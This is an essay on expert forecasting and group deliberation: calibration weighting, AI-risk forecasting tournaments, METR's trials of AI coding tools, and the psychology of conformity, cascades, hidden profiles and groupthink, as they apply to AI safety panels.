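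A fairer test calculates the weights from some of the seed questions and scores the combined forecasts on the rest. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this for 33 professional studies in 2017, using 80 per cent of the seed questions in each study to calculate the weights and repeating the test for the different ways of splitting the questions. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Cooke's weights had the advantage because they gave narrower ranges, which made the forecasts about twice as informative, but equal weights gave better calibration. A government that mainly wants to avoid nasty surprises could reasonably prefer equal weights.

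Robert Clemen re-tested the method in 2008 by leaving out one question at a time and found no clear advantage for it, though Cooke replied that this procedure was biased against performance weights. Calleo notes two other criticisms in the literature, that the weights depend on which seed questions the analyst chooses and that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule. Under such a score, an expert can sometimes expect a better result by reporting something other than what they believe. Calleo adds that related questions may also undermine the hidden-question tests. If one worldwide surge affects both the hidden and visible questions, an expert who happened to foresee it scores well on both.

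The case for weighting depends on some experts being reliably better than others. In 2021 Cooke and colleagues examined 530 experts who had answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. They randomly reassigned the experts to imaginary panels to estimate how much variation luck would produce, and found that the real differences were much too large to be luck. In an older experiment by Cooke and Goossens, teachers at a technical college scored higher than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and information, but not on general knowledge. Seed questions can therefore detect expertise if they are about the right subject.

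None of the organisers of the AI safety meetings described earlier mentions testing participants like this, though it would be feasible for some questions. For example, participants could forecast benchmark scores for models that a company has tested but not yet released, or the results of unpublished safety experiments, which researchers have begun to ask one another to predict. Finding seed questions that resemble "will this research agenda reduce the risk of catastrophe?" would be much harder, because hardly anyone knows the answers to such questions.

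### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI experts now have their own forecasting record, much of it collected by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. As FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains, it brought together experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants answered questions ranging from AI test scores to human extinction. They worked alone, then in teams, and then read other teams' arguments and could revise their answers. FRI offered rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

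The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of argument moved neither group much. If people with money at stake could not agree about AI risk in that time, a workshop that reports broad agreement after a day or two probably either invited people who already agreed or reached agreement on an easier question.

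Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, but the Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups expected much less progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the results AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students.

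| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition-style maths problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A well calibrated forecaster will sometimes give 9 per cent to something that happens, but being surprised four times out of four looks worse. However, all four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so, as with Calleo's terrorist attacks, this was closer to one big mistake than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 30,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 on the experts'.

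FRI found that forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, the opposite of the experts' error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

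Across the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small differences between them were not statistically significant. Both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Yet individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Tetlock's political experts had been less accurate than similar rules two decades earlier.

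The group's median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend. Collective forecasts have also done well elsewhere. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that across about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, predicted probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

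FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so the scored questions don't help us decide whose views about extinction by 2100 to trust. A method like Cooke's could still use such questions to weight forecasts about next year's models.

### FRI's expert panel of 2025 and 2026

FRI then began collecting monthly forecasts from experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and about half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible in the panel's median forecast.

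In one early survey round, held from 18 August to 15 September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The median estimate was 60 per cent (Murphy and colleagues).

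It took about a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, coordinated by mathematicians who did not contribute as subject experts. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed on 20 November (Clay Mathematics Institute, *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026).

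Experts gave the event a 60 per cent chance and it happened, so in one sense the forecast was right, but it was less accurate about timing. If the chance were the same every year, 60 per cent over fifteen years would mean about 6 per cent in the first year. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would presumably have put the first year lower still. This is a single question, but the error is in the same direction as the tournament's.

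The panel has since raised its forecasts of how much AI will change society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 panellists again rated the change they expected by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 in nine months, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89.

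The same round included a question about time horizons, a measure devised by METR, which tests what AI systems can do. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes 80 per cent of the time. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to both year-end forecasts.

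By then the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts on this measure. They expected a model to reach an eight-hour horizon by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030. The superforecasters may have learnt from being wrong in 2022, or the panel's superforecasters may have been different people. Either way, the evidence so far does not suggest that people with a general talent for forecasting predict AI progress better than people who know about AI.

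Even a careful survey can mislead readers about what its experts were forecasting. In one question in its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panellists to predict which scenario for AI progress their fellow panellists would later choose, but at first reported the answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the mistake. Commenters objected to it, and a reader's comment below FRI's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for correcting it. The distinction matters because a panellist may be 70 per cent sure that a scenario will happen and 95 per cent sure that most colleagues will say it did. FRI still asks about artificial general intelligence in this way, but now states explicitly that the question is whether most panellists will agree that it exists.

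### Forecasts of a trial of AI coding tools

The experts discussed so far expected too little of AI, but those in a 2025 trial expected too much. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools.

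Before anyone outside METR knew the results, it asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists to predict how AI would affect the time tasks took. They received a detailed description of the trial and the developers. METR paid them for accuracy, up to $50 each for most and $100 for the rest. On average, the economists predicted that tasks would take 39 per cent less time with AI, and the machine learning specialists predicted 38 per cent. The developers predicted 24 per cent.

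The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer, so the data are compatible with a small slowdown but not with a speed-up of the predicted size. After the trial, the developers still thought AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time.

Economists and machine learning specialists, the two groups of outside experts, gave average forecasts within a percentage point of each other, and both had the wrong sign. Anyone who checked the economists' forecast against the specialists' would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

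The trial cannot show that the experts were overprecise, because METR asked for single figures without ranges. An expert who forecast a 38 per cent time saving may have been very unsure. The reward also penalised large errors mildly. METR asked for the ratio of time without AI to time with it. The right answer was about 0.84, and a 38 per cent saving meant a ratio of about 1.6. Under METR's formula, that forecast would have earned about $20 of the $50, and a forecast of no effect about $49.

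The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted it would save a third or more of the time. But they misjudged its overall effect. Workshop participants could similarly be quite good at ranking safety approaches and much too hopeful about all of them. A funder could then use their ranking but should distrust their predictions of how well each approach will work.

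Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from 16 developers who already knew their large, mature projects extremely well. They also thought better tools might speed up the same developers. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Those ten now took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the newcomers took an estimated 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

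METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the real gain is probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The people and tasks that would have shown the greatest benefit were therefore the most likely to be missing.

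So the experts' forecast of nearly 40 per cent may have been premature rather than absurd. But it was a forecast of what the tools of early 2025 would do for these particular developers, and anyone who relied on it that year would have been misled. The experts underestimated how fast models would improve on tests and in mathematics, but in this one trial they overestimated how much a model that did well on tests would help people at work. A panel judging an AI safety approach often has to estimate both how capable models will become and how well a promising technique will work outside the laboratory, and a single correction for optimism or pessimism will not fix both estimates.

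In May 2026, METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these figures. For example, an early look at respondents' public work suggested that the highest claims were overstated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this is because they had in mind how far people's impressions had been from the measurements in the earlier trial.

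## What does discussion do to a group's judgement?

Individual misjudgements matter less if they cancel out. In 1907 Francis Galton analysed a competition at an English livestock fair, where nearly 800 people had guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter. The middle guess was within 1 per cent of the true weight, because the people who guessed too high roughly balanced those who guessed too low.

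Averages and majority votes depend on diverse and independent opinions, and they fail when most people err in the same direction, as METR's forecasters did about AI coding tools. Discussion tends to make opinions less diverse and independent, but it can also spread knowledge and expose mistakes. Mercier and Claidière describe both effects in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* and report that discussion in small groups has made individual answers more accurate.

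### Going along with the majority

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed groups of students a line and asked which of three others matched its length. All but one person in each group worked for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The real participants agreed with them about 37 per cent of the time in those rounds, although people who did the task alone made almost no mistakes. In 2023 Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with students in Switzerland and got 33 per cent. Paying for correct answers reduced this to 25 per cent.

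Most answers in Asch's experiments were right despite the pressure to conform, and about a quarter of participants never gave in. When one other person gave the right answer, participants followed the majority only about a quarter as often. When they could write their answers instead of saying them aloud, conformity fell by about two-thirds. One open sceptic at a workshop may therefore make several others more willing to say what they think.

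In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. People may think the others know better, or they may want to avoid the discomfort of standing apart. A newcomer to AI safety who defers to a room of specialists for the first reason is often being sensible. Conforming for the second reason adds nothing to the group's knowledge, and career interests can strengthen the pressure to do it. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports this effect, and a researcher at a workshop run by a likely funder has such an incentive.

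### Following whoever spoke first

A group can go wrong even if nobody feels pressure and everyone reasons correctly. Economists call this an information cascade, and Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory in 1997. One urn held two light balls and a dark one, and the other held two dark balls and a light one. They picked an urn at random, and each participant in turn drew a ball in private, put it back and announced a guess about which urn it was.

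Suppose the first two people both announce the light urn, and the third draws a dark ball. The third person can infer that the first two drew light balls, and the dark ball cancels only one of those draws. The odds still favour the light urn by two to one, so the third person should announce it too. Everyone who follows should do the same, whatever they draw, so no announcement after the second adds any information.

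If everyone reasons like this, and people trust their own ball when the evidence is evenly balanced, a long line of people settles on the wrong urn 20 per cent of the time. The first two people both draw the misleading colour with probability 1/9 and both draw the right colour with probability 4/9. Otherwise their draws cancel out and the next pair starts afresh, so the chance of settling on the wrong urn is 1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or 1/5. A person who saw only their own ball would be wrong a third of the time, so hearing earlier guesses does help individuals. But if 21 people each wrote down a guess before anyone spoke, the majority would be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time.

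In Anderson and Holt's experiment, participants fell into a cascade in 41 of the 56 cases where early announcements could have started one. But people may be less prone to cascades than the theory implies. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments in 2010 and found that participants tended to trust their own information even when they would have done better to follow the others.

Workshop participants can also explain their reasoning, whereas Anderson and Holt's participants could only announce a verdict. If each of those participants had seen all the earlier balls, no information would have been lost. A chair can get much the same effect by asking each speaker what evidence they have seen, and by noticing when someone answers that several other people in the room seem convinced.

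### Facts that only one person knows

Evidence can also stay out of the conversation because nobody thinks to mention it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to recommend one of two research agendas. All three know the same three merits of agenda A. Each also knows two merits of agenda B that the others don't.

| | Merits of A | Merits of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana knows | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Ben knows | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
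| Chloe knows | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6 |
| Together they know | 3 merits | 6 merits |

If the merits are equally important, each person prefers A, because they know all three of A's merits but only two of B's six. The group's combined knowledge favours B, but a vote without discussion would be unanimous for A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

Discussion may not solve the problem, because facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up than facts that only one person knows. Suppose each person has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. All three people know each merit of A, so the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. Only one person knows each merit of B, so it comes up 40 per cent of the time. On average the group hears about 2.4 merits of each agenda, and the discussion sounds evenly balanced.

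Ana would still learn, on average, 1.6 of the four merits of B that she did not know. She would then know 3.6 merits of B against three of A, and might narrowly change her mind. But she and the others arrived preferring A, and people tend to bring up points that support what they already think. If each merit of B had only a 20 per cent chance of coming up, Ana would end the meeting knowing 2.8 merits of B on average, so she would still choose A, now with the support of two colleagues.

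Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the original experiment in 1985. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When Stasser and Titus divided the information to create a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, with more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Meeting online instead of in person made no difference.

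By one estimate, almost half of groups would choose wrongly even if their members shared all the relevant information. People judge new facts partly by whether they fit the preference they arrived with.

Experimenters design hidden profiles to mislead. Outside the laboratory, facts may be widely known because they are important, and a group that relies on them will often choose well. But AI safety workshops have the conditions for a hidden profile, because company staff may not be free to share their unpublished results.

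Disagreement helps a group's judgement. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) argue in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* that a group can outdo its members on hidden profiles if it discusses and processes information intensively and without bias. Schulz-Hardt and others had earlier found that groups solved more hidden profiles when their members arrived with different preferences, even if nobody preferred the right option at the start. An organiser can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make people less willing to carry out the decision.

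### Moving to extremes

In 1961 James Stoner found that groups recommended riskier choices than their members had recommended individually. In later experiments, some groups became more cautious. Discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leaned, a pattern psychologists call group polarisation.

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested the effect of discussion on about 60 Colorado residents. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. People's views moved in their anonymous answers as well as in what they said to the group, and disagreement within each group shrank.

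Discussion can strengthen a view that a group's members already share, partly because they hear new arguments for it. Suppose each member of a three-person panel knows two merits of interpretability research that the others don't, and all three know the same drawback. Once they share what they know, each is aware of six merits and one drawback, and everybody leaves more enthusiastic. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of experiments on this effect found that hearing new arguments mattered more than wanting to match or outdo the rest of the group, though both played a part.

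The panel's extra enthusiasm is justified if its members are a fair sample of people who know about interpretability, but not if the organisers invited people because they already liked the subject, which would leave out those who know many drawbacks. The political scientist James Fishkin has run many "deliberative polls", in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing papers and talks in moderated groups. These groups do not consistently move to extremes. AI safety organisers could copy the balanced briefing papers more easily than the random sample.

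### More confidence without more accuracy

People can influence one another without talking. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, in 12 groups of 12. The students estimated quantities such as the number of murders recorded in Switzerland in 2006, and were paid for accuracy. They answered each question five times. Between attempts, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and nothing for the rest.

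When students saw the others' answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the error of the group's combined estimate hardly changed. These students also became more confident in their answers than students who had not seen the others' answers.

Lorenz and colleagues use an equation that shows what happened. A group's squared error (the squared distance between its average estimate and the truth) equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three researchers estimate how many months it will take to build a safety test, and the true answer is 10. Before comparing notes, they estimate 4, 10 and 22. Their average is 12, so the group's squared error is 4. The members' squared errors are 36, 0 and 144, which average 60, and the variance is 56. After comparing notes, they estimate 11, 12 and 13. The average and the group's squared error are unchanged,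 but the variance falls to 0.67 and the members' average squared error falls to 4.67.

The researchers are now much better forecasters individually, but the group has learnt nothing. The first set of answers showed that the project might take anything from 4 to 22 months, whereas someone who saw only the second set would probably plan for 11 to 13 months and be wrong. In the Zurich experiment, too, the estimates changed so that the truth lay closer to the edge of their range.

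Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) replied in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* with an experiment in which people could talk. Students in Pennsylvania estimated quantities privately, discussed each one for 90 seconds in online chat groups of eight to ten, and then estimated again privately. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who answered twice without discussion improved on none. Paying people for the group's accuracy instead of their own made no clear difference. When Gürçay and colleagues reanalysed the Zurich data with their own measures, they found that social influence had helped there too.

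The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gürçay and colleagues measured individual errors, and the equation above implies that the Zurich students also became more accurate individually, because their estimates converged without their combined error rising.

Gürçay and colleagues also found no systematic rise in confidence, but they asked people how many other members of the group would do worse than them. This measures what Moore and Healy would call overplacement, and a person whose answer has moved towards everyone else's has no reason to expect to beat them. Lorenz and colleagues asked how certain people were about the answer itself, which is closer to overprecision.

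### When discussion makes a group more accurate

One condition for discussion to improve a group's judgement is that nobody has too much influence. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) ran an online experiment in which people could see a few others' estimates and revise their own. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate, because the people who started closest to the truth changed their answers least and everyone else moved towards them. When one person was visible to all the others, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether it was good or bad. Becker develops the argument in his dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018).

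In a workshop everyone can hear everyone else, but some people talk much more than others. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, worked out when this helps. Suppose five people estimate that a project will take 2, 3, 4, 5 and 21 months, an average of 7. The person who said 3 does most of the talking and gets 40 per cent of the influence instead of an equal 20 per cent. The other four estimates average 8, so the group's average falls to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 8 = 6 months.

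If the project takes 4 months, the talkative person has improved the group's estimate. Most of the others would also have improved it if they had talked the most, because four of the five first estimates were below the mean, on the same side as the truth. If the project takes 12 months, the talkative person has made the estimate worse, and only the person who said 21 could have improved it. Discussion should therefore help, on average, when more than half of the first estimates are on the same side of the mean as the truth.

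Becker and his co-authors tested this with 4,000 people in groups of 20. Half the groups discussed a question for three minutes in a chat room. Their average estimate became more accurate in 69 per cent of cases when most people's initial estimates were on the same side of the mean as the true answer, and in 40 per cent when they were not. In a reanalysis of older experiments, the figures were 66 and 36 per cent. The most talkative people strongly influenced the result but were no more accurate than the quiet ones.

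The other groups exchanged only numbers, as in the 2017 experiment, but this time their averages improved in 45 per cent of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. Groups still tended to improve when their more accurate members changed their answers less, but this did not happen often enough to produce a reliable benefit. Equal influence is not enough, because the people who know most also have to change their answers least. Confident people with a favourite theory are also hard to persuade, even if they know less.

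A panel cannot check whether most of its members are on the same side of the mean as the truth without knowing the truth. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) offer a partial solution in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that unequal influence tended to help when a few first estimates were far higher than the rest, because an influential person usually pulled the average back from those extremes. When the estimates were spread evenly, equal influence worked better. An organiser can see how the estimates are spread by looking at the private estimates. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that groups that often answer the same type of question could learn from their record which arrangement suits them, but panels that judge research agendas rarely have such a record.

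The most encouraging result for face-to-face discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), in which 5,180 people at an event estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants answered alone, then agreed on answers to some of the questions in groups of five, then answered alone again. The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Having a second attempt did not explain this, because answers to questions the groups had not discussed hardly improved.

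But a single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' private estimates. The gain appeared only with three or more groups. Discussion drew people within a group together and pushed different groups further apart, much as in Colorado, and averaging the groups cancelled some of their separate errors. If the same holds for AI safety, an organiser with 40 experts would do better to split them into eight groups that don't talk to each other than to hold one large meeting and report its conclusion.

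The groups also seem to have done more than merge their guesses. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple ways of combining the members' first answers, and the real groups beat all of them. One of the seven gave more weight to the people who changed their minds least, an idea from *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, participants mostly said they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

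Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, recorded such conversations to see how the groups reasoned. A group can estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower by averaging its members' guesses, or by reasoning that the tower is like a 100-storey building with storeys of about 3.5 metres. Among 125 groups of four, those that broke the question into parts were somewhat more accurate, though the correlation was only 0.2. In a second experiment, 60 groups were told either to break the question down or to combine their first answers, and breaking it down worked better. A third experiment found that breaking questions down helped groups more than it helped individuals working alone.

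In these experiments, discussion helped when people answered privately first, met in small, independent groups, and discussed reasons as well as numbers. The questions all had definite answers that people could approach with everyday knowledge. A panel could similarly break down the question of whether an agenda is promising by separately estimating the chances that the method works at all, that it still works on more capable models, and that companies adopt it. Nobody yet knows whether the gain in accuracy would carry over to such questions.

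### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Two groups can also talk for months and hardly change their views, as happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive format, adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would settle the matter. The collaboration ran in April and May 2023, and Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

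The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Over the project, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

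The arguments account for only part of even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not explain the result, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could operate on their own and resist attempts to shut them down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap of nearly 23 percentage points by only about 1.2.

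The sides disagreed about how the world works. Sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. Worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the earlier tournament's results. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. They support this by noting that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

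The 22 participants were an unusually hard test because they were chosen for their strong disagreement, and people with milder differences might have moved further. Still, the project suggests that discussion can remove disagreements that arise because one person knows something the others don't, or has made a mistake the others can check, but may not remove others. A hidden profile is the clearest case of a disagreement that discussion can remove. By April 2023 the main arguments about AI risk were public, so there may have been few unshared facts left to pool.

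Conversation can also reveal that people are answering different questions. When the institute asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent. Many sceptics also regarded their own estimates of existential risk as worryingly high. People whose estimates differ more than a hundredfold on one question may therefore still agree that the problem deserves work.

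Discussion is much less effective at removing differences in people's starting assumptions, which usually last until events resolve them, and it cannot settle a difference in values by supplying more facts.

An adversarial collaboration can be useful even if nobody changes their mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had taken part in one whether they or their opponents had changed their minds. About 34 per cent said someone had, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers. One said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. For a funder, a precise account of why two camps disagree may be more useful than a statement they both accept.

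### Writing judgements down first

The simplest protection against most of these problems is for participants to write down their judgements before anyone speaks. Deutsch and Gerard tested this in 1955 with a version of Asch's experiment. Participants who wrote down their answer before hearing the others followed the wrong majority much less often. This worked even when they wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each round, so nobody else would see the answer.

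Private judgements also prevent cascades, because nobody has an earlier speaker to follow. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt compared voting privately with voting in turn after seeing earlier votes. The majority was wrong more often when people could see earlier votes, although individual votes were more accurate on average.

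Hidden profiles need more care. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learnt the others' preferences at the start of a discussion paid less attention to the facts that followed and made worse decisions. An organiser who collects private scores and shows them immediately could therefore worsen the group's decision. It would be better to ask each participant for a score, a range, and two or three facts that the others may not know. The chair could then present the facts anonymously and withhold the scores until the group has discussed the facts.

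At the end, participants should privately score the same list again, and the organisers should publish both sets of scores. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all move from A to B after hearing one another's facts, the change is good evidence that the meeting was worth holding. If the average stays the same and only the spread shrinks, a funder should plan around the wider spread from before the meeting.

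## What is groupthink, and does the AI safety community show it?

Private scoring protects people from pressure on the day of a meeting, but it does less for people who have worked together for years. The psychologist Irving Janis studied such groups, and in 1971 he introduced the term groupthink, modelled on George Orwell's "doublethink". Groupthink occurs when members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically.

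Janis based the theory on American disasters. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, lists the original four: the failure to prepare Pearl Harbor for attack in 1941, Truman's decision to send troops into North Korea in 1950, Kennedy's approval of the Bay of Pigs invasion, and Johnson's escalation of the Vietnam War. Janis compared these with two successes, the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In 1982 Janis added the Watergate cover-up to the failures.

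Arthur Schlesinger, a historian advising President Kennedy, opposed the Bay of Pigs invasion in a memo but said little against it in the decisive meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took him aside and told him the president had made up his mind. Janis called Schlesinger's silence self-censorship and Robert Kennedy a "mindguard", someone who shields the group from unwelcome views. Eighteen months later, during the Cuban missile crisis, the president and many of the same advisers questioned outside experts, split into subgroups and sometimes met without him.

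### Conditions, symptoms and faults

Janis thought groupthink required a cohesive group and was more likely if the group was cut off from outsiders, the leader promoted a favourite option, nobody insisted on a methodical procedure and members shared a background and an ideology. He thought stress made it worse, especially when members had recently failed at something or saw little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

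According to the theory, groupthink produces eight symptoms. Members think the group is invulnerable and take its morality for granted. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They censor themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some also appoint themselves "mindguards", who shield the group from information that contradicts its views.

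Groupthink results in a poor decision process. The group considers few options and objectives, gathers little information and notices mainly what supports the option it prefers. It doesn't examine the risks of that option, reconsider those it rejected or make a contingency plan. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) quotes a passage in which Janis insisted that a few symptoms were not enough for a diagnosis, and that an observer should find practically all of them, along with the conditions that lead to groupthink and these faults in the decision process.

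### What the historical cases support

Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, tabulates 17 later case studies, nearly all of which found groupthink. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the researchers picked decisions that they already knew had gone badly. Researchers could also redefine the group when a case did not fit the theory. Bertram Raven found that the dozen people around President Nixon during Watergate did not much like one another. Janis replied that the real decision-makers were a core of five who did like one another.

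Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989, splitting the missile crisis into a hasty first decision to respond with force and a careful second one to impose a blockade. He counted how many of eight conditions each case met. Pearl Harbor, a supposed groupthink case, met three, the Marshall Plan met four, and the careful missile decision and the Bay of Pigs each met five. The number of conditions therefore didn't separate bad decisions from good ones, but McCauley thought three conditions did: isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes an option, and members who are alike.

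McCauley also found that people in four of the six groupthink cases had come to believe the group's view. In the other two, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some had gone along in public while doubting it in private. An anonymous ballot would reveal these private doubts but could not correct a view that people sincerely held.

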